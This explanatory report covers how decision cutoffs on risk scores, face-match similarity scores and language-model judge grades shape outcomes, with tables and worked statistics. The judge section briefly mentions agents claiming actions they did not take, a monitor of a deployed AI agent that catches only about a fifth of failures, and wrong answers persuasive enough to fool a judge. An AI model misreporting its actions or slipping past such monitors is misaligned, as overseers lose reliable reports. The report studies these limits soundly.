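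Other external tests also found weak performance on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between hospitals. The studies used alert thresholds of 5, 6 and 8.

### Alerts that come too late

An alert is most useful if it arrives before doctors suspect sepsis. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score. A test that includes scores from after the order gives the model credit for something the doctor already suspected. In the 2021 study, including scores from up to three hours after the onset of sepsis raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.80.

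Stricter timing has the opposite effect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in external tests of the original model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest, slightly worse than guessing, came from a test that excluded scores produced after doctors had recognised sepsis.

### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which it can adjust using data from each health system's past patients. In February 2025, Epic staff told Wong, Currey and colleagues that AUROCs at three sites were between 0.83 and 0.86 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

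The researchers tested the new version in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better at every site. To compare the sites, they found the alert level at each that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The share of visits flagged, shown in the table, is calculated from their other figures.

| Health system | AUROC | Alert level | Visits flagged | Flagged visits with sepsis |
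|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 19% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 15% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 8% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 5% | 20% |

Emory would catch more cases but raise more false alarms if it copied Michigan's alert level of 14, and Michigan would miss more cases if it copied Emory's level of 37. Hospitals also need a local test even when the AUROC is high. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were less likely to be right than Oregon's because sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the visits tested at MetroHealth, compared with 6.4% at Oregon.

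Hospitals that upgrade their sepsis model face the same problem as doctors who switch to PREVENT. If Michigan had kept the original model's alert level of 6, the new model would have flagged at least 19% of visits, and probably many more.

The new model's accuracy depends much less on late scores. An order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test can indicate that staff suspect sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first such order, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

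These results exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. With these patients included, the alerts caught about 42% of cases rather than 60%, although doctors may already have recognised many of the early cases.

Doctors' decisions also affect which patients count as having sepsis. The definition requires a culture and antibiotics, so it omits cases that nobody treated. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both could help a patient meet the definition, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers think this had little effect, because sepsis rates stayed similar after the switch to the new model and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one. The study was not designed to show whether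 the alerts saved lives.

### Alert workload

The figures in the table treat each hospital visit as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. Wong and colleagues also counted every score above the alert level. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, or 4 to 8 for each one followed by sepsis at any later point in the stay. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

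A test should include this workload because it affects how much harm a false alarm does. The formula for the best cutoff assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. But on a busy ward, each extra alert takes time from other patients, and staff who see too many may start to ignore them. If each check takes 10 minutes, checking every flagged visit once would take about 31 hours per 1,000 visits at Michigan and about 9 at MetroHealth. A hospital that can't spare 31 hours in effect has a quota. It may need a higher alert level even if it considers missed sepsis just as serious as other hospitals do.

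### Inferring a cutoff from practice

A supplier can test its score at the cutoff doctors actually use if it can find out what that cutoff is. Hospitals can tell the supplier their sepsis alert levels. For drugs, the supplier may be able to infer the cutoff from prescriptions. Researchers have shown that this is feasible for statins, using the Pooled Cohort Equations and records of which patients received the drug.

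*What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* describes a simple method for drugs that prevent blood clots in hospital patients. It fits a curve to the relationship between a patient's estimated risk, *r*, and the odds of receiving the drug:

ln(odds of treatment) = *a* + *b* × *r*.

The implied cutoff is the risk at which half of patients receive the drug, which suggests that doctors see its benefits and harms as evenly balanced at that risk. The odds of treatment are then 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the cutoff is −*a*/*b*. If *a* is −3 and *b* is 40, the cutoff is 3/40, or 7.5%.

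The supplier can then check calibration and net benefit near 7.5%, where errors in the score are most likely to change decisions. Hospitals could also use the method to monitor whether treatment is drifting from a guideline.

The result describes what doctors do, which may differ from what they should do and from what they say they do. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that doctors' intuitive estimates of their cutoffs don't match the ones they apply.

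Patients' choices complicate the estimate too. Only about 40% of people who qualify for a preventive statin take one, so the risk at which half of patients take a statin may be well above the level at which doctors start recommending it. The inferred cutoff also depends on the score doctors were using, so a supplier would need to convert a 7.5% cutoff inferred from the Pooled Cohort Equations before using it to test PREVENT.

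### What suppliers must disclose

Starting in January 2025, a US federal rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 items of information about the predictive tools they supplied. The items include the tool's purpose and inputs, how the developer tested its accuracy and fairness, and how the developer will maintain it. Developers may state that results from outside data are unavailable. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements. Michigan and Emory would not have learned from a supplier's own tests, even if fully disclosed, that they needed alert levels of 14 and 37 to catch the same share of sepsis cases.

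## Face-recognition searches by British police

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera or a shop's CCTV, they can compare it with more than 19 million photographs taken after arrests. Software gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the closest faces that score above a cutoff. The national body for police chiefs sets this cutoff. In 2024 it raised the cutoff to reduce racial and other bias, then reversed the change a month later because forces were getting fewer leads.

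### How the cutoff went up and came down

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought the algorithm from the company Cognitec and provides it to police forces through the Police National Database. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) sets the cutoff, and forces run the searches, about 25,000 a month according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A false match mainly threatens someone in the database who resembles the person in the picture. Police may have arrested this lookalike years ago over something unrelated, and may now treat them as a possible suspect.

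A similarity score isn't a probability, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that two photographs have a 90% chance of showing the same person. Police chiefs therefore can't work out a cutoff only from how harmful each kind of error is. They also need to know from testing how many true and false matches each cutoff produces.

Signs of bias had appeared by 2022, when Home Office tests of an updated algorithm found many more correct matches than before, but also more false positives for women than for men. The department later commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reconstructs what happened next from internal police documents. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women,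 Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered a higher cutoff, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned any possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that a once effective tactic was now of little use. The NPCC reversed its decision the following month.

Those two percentages don't show how many suspects the police missed because of the higher cutoff. Suppose forces run 1,000 searches, and only 150 of the people pictured are in the database. The lower cutoff finds all 150 and returns only wrong faces in another 410 searches. The higher cutoff finds 140 and returns no wrong faces, so it removes 410 false leads and loses 10 true ones. Suppose instead that 500 of the people are in the database, but many of the pictures are so blurred that true matches score poorly. The lower cutoff finds all 500 and returns only wrong faces in 60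 searches, while the higher one again finds 140, losing 360 true leads. Both cases give 56% and 14%, and the police could tell them apart only with a record of which matches proved correct.

### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results at a range of cutoffs. The researchers recruited 401 volunteers through acting agencies and the police cadets, and put one custody-style photograph of each into a database with about 180,000 "filler" images. The filler images were real custody photographs of about 116,000 people, with equal numbers of images of Asian, Black and white men and women.

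The researchers then searched the database with 3,513 other pictures of the volunteers, including selfies and snapshots from phones and cameras. Each search had a true match in the database. They ran another 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph left out of the database, so any face the software returned was wrong.

With no cutoff, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a ranked list always has somebody at the top, even when the person in the picture isn't in the database, so a cutoff is needed for the software to return nobody. Among searches with no true match, the false positive rate in the table is the share that returned at least one face.

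| Cutoff | True matches found | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

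The wrong faces mostly belonged to the same group as the person in the picture. The system evidently gives higher scores to pairs of different Black women than to pairs of different white men, so a single cutoff produces far more false matches for Black women. Asian men and women fell between these two groups, with false positive rates of 5.3% and 3.0% at a cutoff of 0.8.

Wilding and Boffey report that, at certain settings, the system produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. This compares 9.9% with 0.1% at a cutoff of 0.8. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the ratio is very imprecise because the 0.1% seems to come from a single search. The 9.9% comes from 60 women, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.7 reduces the ratio to about five to one but widens the gap from 10 percentage points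 to 57, so a falling ratio doesn't mean the system has become fairer.

Raising the cutoff to 0.9 removes the false positives, but the rate of finding true matches also differs by race. At that setting the software found 97.9% of true matches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. A missed match doesn't harm the suspect, but it may matter a great deal to the victim of the crime.

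The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cutoff police were using, but the Home Office disclosed that the operational setting finds over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's results, that happens only at a cutoff of about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women is roughly 10% or more.

### Equitable at one cutoff and not at another

The laboratory calls a system "equitable" if its performance doesn't vary between groups, if the variation isn't statistically significant, or if the variation makes no real difference to the people affected. For false positives, Cognitec's algorithm meets the first condition at a cutoff of 0.9, where it produces none, and the second at 0.85, where the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. At 0.8 it meets neither. The finding therefore applies to the algorithm at a particular cutoff, and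 a buyer who hears only that the algorithm is equitable doesn't know whether it will be equitable at the cutoff they use.

The second condition also depends on the size of the test. At 0.85, 1.2% of searches for Black women returned a wrong face, compared with none for white women. With several thousand volunteers, that difference might well have been statistically significant.

The National Physical Laboratory's later *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that compares passers-by on a live camera feed with a watchlist of people police are looking for. At a cutoff of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the list. With 18,000 faces on the list, it raised a false alert for about 1 in 5,700 people who were not on it. The laboratory judged the software equitable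 at cutoffs of 55 and 63, but not at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000, because false alerts differed significantly between groups. The worst-affected group had more than 1 false alert per 1,000 people, the limit that police guidance suggests for most uses.

A shorter watchlist produces proportionally fewer false alerts, because each passer-by is compared with fewer strangers. With 1,800 faces instead of 18,000, the worst-affected group might have come within the limit at the same cutoff of 50. Whether a system is judged fair can therefore depend on the watchlist's length as well as the cutoff. At a cutoff of 55, the share of volunteers recognised also varied by location, from 84% in videos from one day on Oxford Street to 93% in videos from a day at Piccadilly Circus. This was slightly more than the variation between demographic groups.

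Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had argued over a cutoff in 2018. The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At the default cutoff of 80%, the software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of them were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Amazon replied that police should use a cutoff of 99%, and that it had found no false matches at that setting with a much larger set of photographs. But Amazon had chosen the 80% default, and the software let police forces keep it.

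### Larger databases, worse pictures and a different mix of people

The police search a database about 100 times the size of the laboratory's. In the Corsight test, the National Physical Laboratory assumed that false positives rise roughly in proportion to database size, as long as the rate stays low. By that rule, Cognitec's rate of 0.2% at a cutoff of 0.85 would become roughly 20% across 19 million photographs. This estimate is rough because the real database has a different mix of people and officers may be able to narrow a search. But it suggests a cutoff that looks safe in the test could produce many false matches in use.

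The test pictures were also better than many that police work with. They were in focus, showed the whole face and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. The National Physical Laboratory warns that the range of scores can change with image quality, so police may need a different cutoff for poorer pictures. The pictures in police databases can also be poor, according to a watchdog's review of Scottish police covered in FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*.

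The laboratory also assumed equal numbers of pictures from each group when it reported who appears among the wrong faces, but police mostly search for men. It therefore recalculated its results as if police searched for the same mix of people that they arrest. The table shows who the top wrong face would be at a cutoff of 0.7. The shares of searches in the third column come from the arrest figures the laboratory used.

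| Group | Share of wrong faces, equal mix | Share of searches, arrest mix | Share of wrong faces, arrest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. This is true of each group's total of wrong faces, since changing the mix cuts Black women's share from 37% to 9% and makes white men the largest group. But the bias remains under the new mix, where Black women account for 1% of the searches and 9% of the wrong faces, while white men account for 69% of the searches and 29% of the wrong faces.

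An unbiased algorithm wouldn't remove every disparity either. Black men make up about 2% of the population of England and Wales but 9% of these arrests. If police search for people in the same proportions as they arrest them, Black men will make up a far larger share of the wrong faces returned than of the population, whatever the cutoff.

### Human review and the regulators

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every match. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews the match and looks for other evidence. The department treats a match as intelligence rather than evidence and says nobody acts on the algorithm's output alone. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the safeguards worked.

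The laboratory didn't test human review, so its false positive rates don't measure how often people are wrongly suspected. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match. The APCC, which represents the elected police and crime commissioners, said that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design" and that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards.

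The inspectorate has since found weaknesses in the checks. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and that police didn't always record their searches. Without those records, it is hard to find out how often a match was right. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which left the people in them open to false matches.

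The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If that percentage is comparable with the earlier ones, searches were returning possible matches even more often than before the brief change in 2024. The pictures or the database may have changed too, so this doesn't prove the cutoff had fallen.

The Home Office and the forces have different duties. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2025) described the department as the "provider" of the system and forces as its "users". She said the department had commissioned the test so that forces could assure themselves that they were meeting their legal duty to consider equality. Jones didn't mention the cutoff, which the NPCC chose. The NPCC is neither the provider nor, in the ordinary sense, a user. To meet its duty, a force would need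 to know both the cutoff and the laboratory's results for it. Those results came out more than a year after police chiefs first learned of the bias.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias at about the same time as the public. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had heard about it only the week before. She called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. If the ICO had known in September 2024, it could have asked whether the higher cutoff was worth keeping. By the time it found out, police had been using the restored setting for over a year.

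Essex Police identified possible problems with accuracy and bias in its live face recognition and paused its use before the ICO came to audit the force, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and pictures. Idemia's algorithm uses a different scale. Every true match scored at least 3,981 and no wrong face scored above 3,051, so any cutoff between those scores gave no errors for any group.

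Outside that range, differences between groups appeared again. At a cutoff of 2,010, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 and over. It was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but the laboratory couldn't rule out chance as the reason for that difference. At a cutoff of 7,727, there were no false positives, but the software found 90.2% of true matches for Black women and 95.3% for Black men.

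In real use, the range of perfect cutoffs may be narrower or may not exist. The closest stranger among 19 million people will usually score higher than the closest among 180,000, and blurred pictures will lower the scores of true matches. Even with no false positives in 3,914 searches, the true rate could be nearly 0.08%, if the searches are treated as independent. On a database 100 times as large, that could mean false positives in about 8% of searches. A cutoff near the top of the range would leave more margin against false positives, and a trial on real police searches could show whether it was enough.

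In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin such a trial early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that the algorithm should be in operation that year. But on 4 November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces would be able to roll it out "from next year". In 2025 the Home Office had said police could use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation", which matches the laboratory's findings. By November 2026 it was calling the algorithm "without bias", with no mention of the setting.

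The same announcement promised a law requiring independent tests of police technology for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that a new oversight body will monitor compliance and enforce standards, and in extreme cases could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. If the tests cover only the algorithm and not the cutoff that police use, Cognitec's algorithm could pass based on its false positives at a cutoff of 0.9, and police chiefs could then lower the cutoff to 0.8.

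## Language-model judges whose scores become pass or fail

Developers use *judge models*, language models that grade other models' answers, because having people grade thousands of answers is too slow and expensive. Like a face-match score, a judge model's grade isn't a probability, so a team that sets a cutoff on it has to find out what each grade means.

### From grades to decisions

The team gives the judge a question, an answer and a *rubric*, which lists the criteria and describes what earns each grade, often from 1 to 5. Software then combines the grades. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a judge compares an answer with a reference answer twice, reading the texts in a different order each time. The judge gives a grade of 0, 2 or 4 on each reading, and the software divides the grades by 4 and averages them. An answer with one 4 and one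 2 gets 0.75, which passes a cutoff of 0.7 but fails a cutoff of 0.8.

A team assembling training data keeps only the answers that pass. The publisher of a benchmark reports the percentage that pass. A team deciding whether to release a model compares that percentage with a pass mark, and changing either the pass mark or the cutoff that turns each score into a pass or fail can change the decision.

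### One judge more lenient than four others

In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models as customer-support agents in 500 simulated conversations for the company Dialpad. They based the tasks on about 350,000 real transcripts. Five judges graded every conversation from 1 to 5 on how well the agent followed the required workflow, used its tools, kept to its guardrails (the company's rules), communicated, and resolved the request efficiently.

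A conversation passed if it reached an appropriate outcome and scored at least 4 for both workflow and guardrails. The agent also had to avoid claiming actions it hadn't taken and pass an automatic check of its tool use. All five judges received the same rubric, but Gemma-4-31B gave higher average grades than the other four on every criterion. The table shows the average grades for workflow and guardrails, and the share of conversations that the best agent, GPT-5.4, passed.

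| Judge | Average workflow grade, all agents | Average guardrail grade, all agents | GPT-5.4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.35 | 3.71 | 33.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.42 | 4.03 | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 4.37 | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.72 | 4.11 | 50.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.03 | 4.58 | 58.6% |

If a company released any agent that passed at least half of its conversations, it would release three of the 17 with Gemma as the judge, one with Qwen and none with the other judges. A judge with a low average grade can still pass more conversations than other judges. Gemini gave the lowest average workflow grade but passed more of GPT-5.4's conversations than GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 did. Its workflow grades were more spread out, so more of them may have reached 4.

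The choice of judge mattered much less for ranking the agents. All five judges ranked GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.4-mini second and Gemini 2.5 Flash third. The judges are therefore interchangeable for a team that only wants the best available agent, but not for a team with a fixed pass mark.

On average, two judges gave the same verdict on 84% of conversations. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most conversations failed. Two judges that each passed 20% of conversations at random would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.52.

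The study had no human grades, so it shows that Gemma was more lenient than the other four judges, but not whether Gemma was too lenient or the others were too strict.

### Judges stricter than people

Language-model judges may grade more strictly than people do, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which compared five automated judges with human raters on 5,003 items from seven public benchmarks. Three of the judges were language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted grade and no explanation.

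The researchers divided the items into nine panels, seven of which mostly used graded scales. On six of those seven, Jev and all three language models gave lower grades on average than people did. The gap was widest for essays by learners of English. People gave a 4 or 5 in 36.3% of cases, while none of these four judges did so in more than 4.2%. If a team set a cutoff of 4 because human experts considered a 4 good, these judges would reject almost every essay.

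Rounding exaggerates this gap, because nearly half of the human averages for these essays fell exactly between two grades and the researchers rounded them up. The researchers tentatively suggest that the raters also followed conventions that the judges' rubric didn't mention. The Decider graded the essays about as accurately as one human rater would, so automated judges don't have to be this strict.

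Asking several judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. On the graded panels, the language models gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on its most confident errors. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. The agreement among the four stricter judges in the customer-support study is therefore weak evidence that Gemma was wrong.

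### Two default settings on two curves

Comparing judges at their default settings can mislead a buyer even when human labels are available. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how a judge responds to edits. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the wording, and change it when an edit changes whether the answer is right. The paper calls the share of meaningful edits that change the verdict "sensitivity". A judge that reacts to smaller differences will change its verdict on more meaningful edits but also on more harmless ones, so each setting is a point on a curve relating the two rates.

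Chen and colleagues prove that the judge with the higher reported sensitivity can be the worse one. In a hypothetical example with two poor judges at their default settings, judge X detects 90% of meaningful edits but keeps its verdict after only 10% of harmless ones, while judge Y detects 10% of meaningful edits and keeps its verdict after 95% of harmless ones. If Y is adjusted to detect 90% of meaningful edits, it keeps its verdict after 15% of harmless ones, so it beats X at the same sensitivity. It also beats X at other matched settings. The proof does not show how often such reversals happen.

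The paper also tested seven real judges on edited scientific claims, with human annotators deciding which edits mattered. At settings where the judges kept their verdicts after at least 90% of harmless edits, they changed their verdicts after only 32% of meaningful ones. They were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more situations than edits that made it sound more certain.

The same reversal can occur with *sensitivity* in its usual sense, which from here on means the share of good answers that a judge passes. *Specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails. Suppose one judge gives only "pass" or "fail" and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60. A second judge gives grades from 1 to 5, and at its default cutoff of 4 it has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The first judge is more sensitive at these settings. But if the team lowers the second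 judge's cutoff to 3, its sensitivity rises to 0.95 and its specificity falls to 0.70, and both are then higher than the first judge's.

The team could discover this only because the second judge gave grades. Chen and colleagues recommend asking every judge for a graded verdict and applying the cutoff afterwards, which recovers the curve even if the supplier doesn't disclose how the judge works. The table shows this method applied to 1,300 answers, 1,000 of which people labelled good and 300 bad.

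| Cutoff | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 950 | 90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 80% |
| 4 | 800 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 63% |
| 5 | 500 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 39% |

A team with a pass mark of 70% would release the model at a cutoff of 3 but hold it back at a cutoff of 4, although the answers are the same.

Five grades give only a few points on the curve. This team can't choose a specificity of 0.85, for example. A judge that gives almost every answer a 4 leaves the team hardly any choice. A finer scale may help if the judge uses the whole range.

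### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A team that knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can work out the true pass rate from the observed one. The judge passes some good answers and some bad ones, so

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

At a cutoff of 3, an observed rate of 80% implies a true rate of (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or 77%. At a cutoff of 4, the observed rate for the same answers is 62.7%, and the formula gives (0.627 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.577 / 0.75, or 77% again.

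This correction dates from 1978, when epidemiologists used it for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and shows when the uncorrected rate is too high or too low. At a cutoff of 3, the observed rate is too high when fewer than about 86% of answers are good, and too low above that. At a cutoff of 4, it is too low when more than 20% are good. The judge's errors also shrink the apparent difference between two models. At a cutoff of 3, a true improvement of 10 percentage points appears as 6.5, because the true difference is multiplied by the formula's denominator, 0.65.

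The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels. If it labels 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected 77% a margin of error of about 6 points either way, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. The team would get almost the same margin by labelling 200 random answers and not using the judge.

The judge can reduce the margin only if it is accurate enough. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and even then the judge helps only when roughly half the answers are good. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A less accurate judge can still save labour if the team reuses the same 200 labels to correct many later evaluations and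 the judge's error rates stay the same.

### When the correction fails

The correction still works if the proportion of good answers changes, as long as the judge passes the same share of good answers and the same share of bad answers as before. Elkan's conversion for scores from a different population relies on a similar assumption.

Suppose the next version of the chatbot is no better, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge passes half of them instead of 30%. The observed pass rate rises from 80% to 85%. Using the old error rates, the team would calculate a true rate of 84%, up from 77%, and conclude that the chatbot had improved by seven points. The team would have to label some of the new version's answers to find the mistake.

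*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores can make a comparison between real models less accurate. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions more accurately than Qwen 2.5 7B, by 4.8 percentage points. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and its uncorrected verdicts put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased Qwen's false lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 that wrongly excluded a lead for Gemma.

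The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. For Gemma's biology answers, the value was only 0.09. At zero, the judge would pass good and bad answers equally often, and no formula could recover the true rate.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from a 64-point lead for Qwen to a 53-point lead for Gemma. A method called PPI++ did better, correctly putting Gemma ahead, although its estimate of 15 points was about three times the true lead. PPI++ starts with the share of good answers in a sample that people have labelled. It then adjusts that share using the difference between the judge's pass rates on all answers and on the sample, with a smaller adjustment when the judge is worse.

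Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims if they differ or are low. These precautions aren't always enough. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's error rates didn't differ clearly between them. The shared correction still gave Qwen a 9-point lead, with an interval that excluded zero.

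The formula can also give impossible results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a judge that decides whether pairs of items from different reviewers are similar. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so it should call at least 3.2% of pairs similar even if none are. An observed rate of 2% would imply a true rate of about −1.4%, so the study replaces any negative result with zero.

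A judge that looks for faults may miss most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring a deployed transaction-handling AI agent caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge catches a fifth of all faults and raises no false alarms, a reported fault rate of 5% means a true rate of 25%. The paper notes that it can't give an exact correction, because it didn't measure false alarms and counted patterns rather than individual faults.

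It also argues that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people check some cases. A judge that misses most fault patterns may have no chance of catching some of them, however common they are. If the judge instead had a one-in-five chance of catching every kind of fault, the argument would be too pessimistic, since zero flags in a large sample would show that faults were rare.

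### Recalibrating grades against human labels

The correction fixes the total but doesn't show which answers the judge got wrong. A team filtering training data needs to know how likely an answer is to be good, given its grade. It can find out by comparing grades with human labels, just as a lender can compare scores with repayments. The table makes this comparison for the same 1,300 answers.

| Grade | Good | Bad | Share good |
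|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 3 | 99% |
| 4 | 300 | 12 | 96% |
| 3 | 150 | 75 | 67% |
| 2 | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The team can now choose its cutoff by weighing the harm of each kind of error, as a lender or doctor would. If keeping a bad answer is as harmful as discarding a good one, it should keep grades of 3 and above. If keeping a bad answer is four times as harmful, it should keep only grades of 4 and 5, which have at least an 80% chance of being good.

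The percentages in the table depend on what share of the answers are good. If a weaker chatbot produced equal numbers of good and bad answers and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only 37.5% of answers graded 3 would be good. Even the team that considers both errors equally harmful should then raise its cutoff to 4. The team therefore needs labels for some of the answers it is filtering, or an estimate of how many of them are good.

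A judge whose scores correlate highly with human grades may still need recalibration. Han and colleagues point out that a judge's scores can correlate perfectly with people's even if it always grades too harshly. They compared 54 judges with three expert annotators on 1,994 answers. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the experts, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, or more closely.

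Teams can also use human labels to decide which judges to rely on for each answer. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a separate model for each of ten judges to predict whether its grade will be close to a human expert's. For every new answer, their system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their grades, weighting each grade by that reliability. If a judge with a predicted reliability of 0.9 gives a 4 and one with 0.6 gives a 2, the combined grade is 3.2.

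The combined grades correlated better with human grades than those of any single judge or fixed panel. But the researchers chose and tested the system with a measure that depends only on the order of the grades, so a team that uses a cutoff would need to recalibrate the combined grades too.

### Judges that abstain

A judge could instead give a verdict only when it is likely to be right. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let the user limit the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives. They measure the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false", and use labelled answers to find how much uncertainty they can accept. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, with a second cutoff for the new verdict. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains, and the answer should go to a person.

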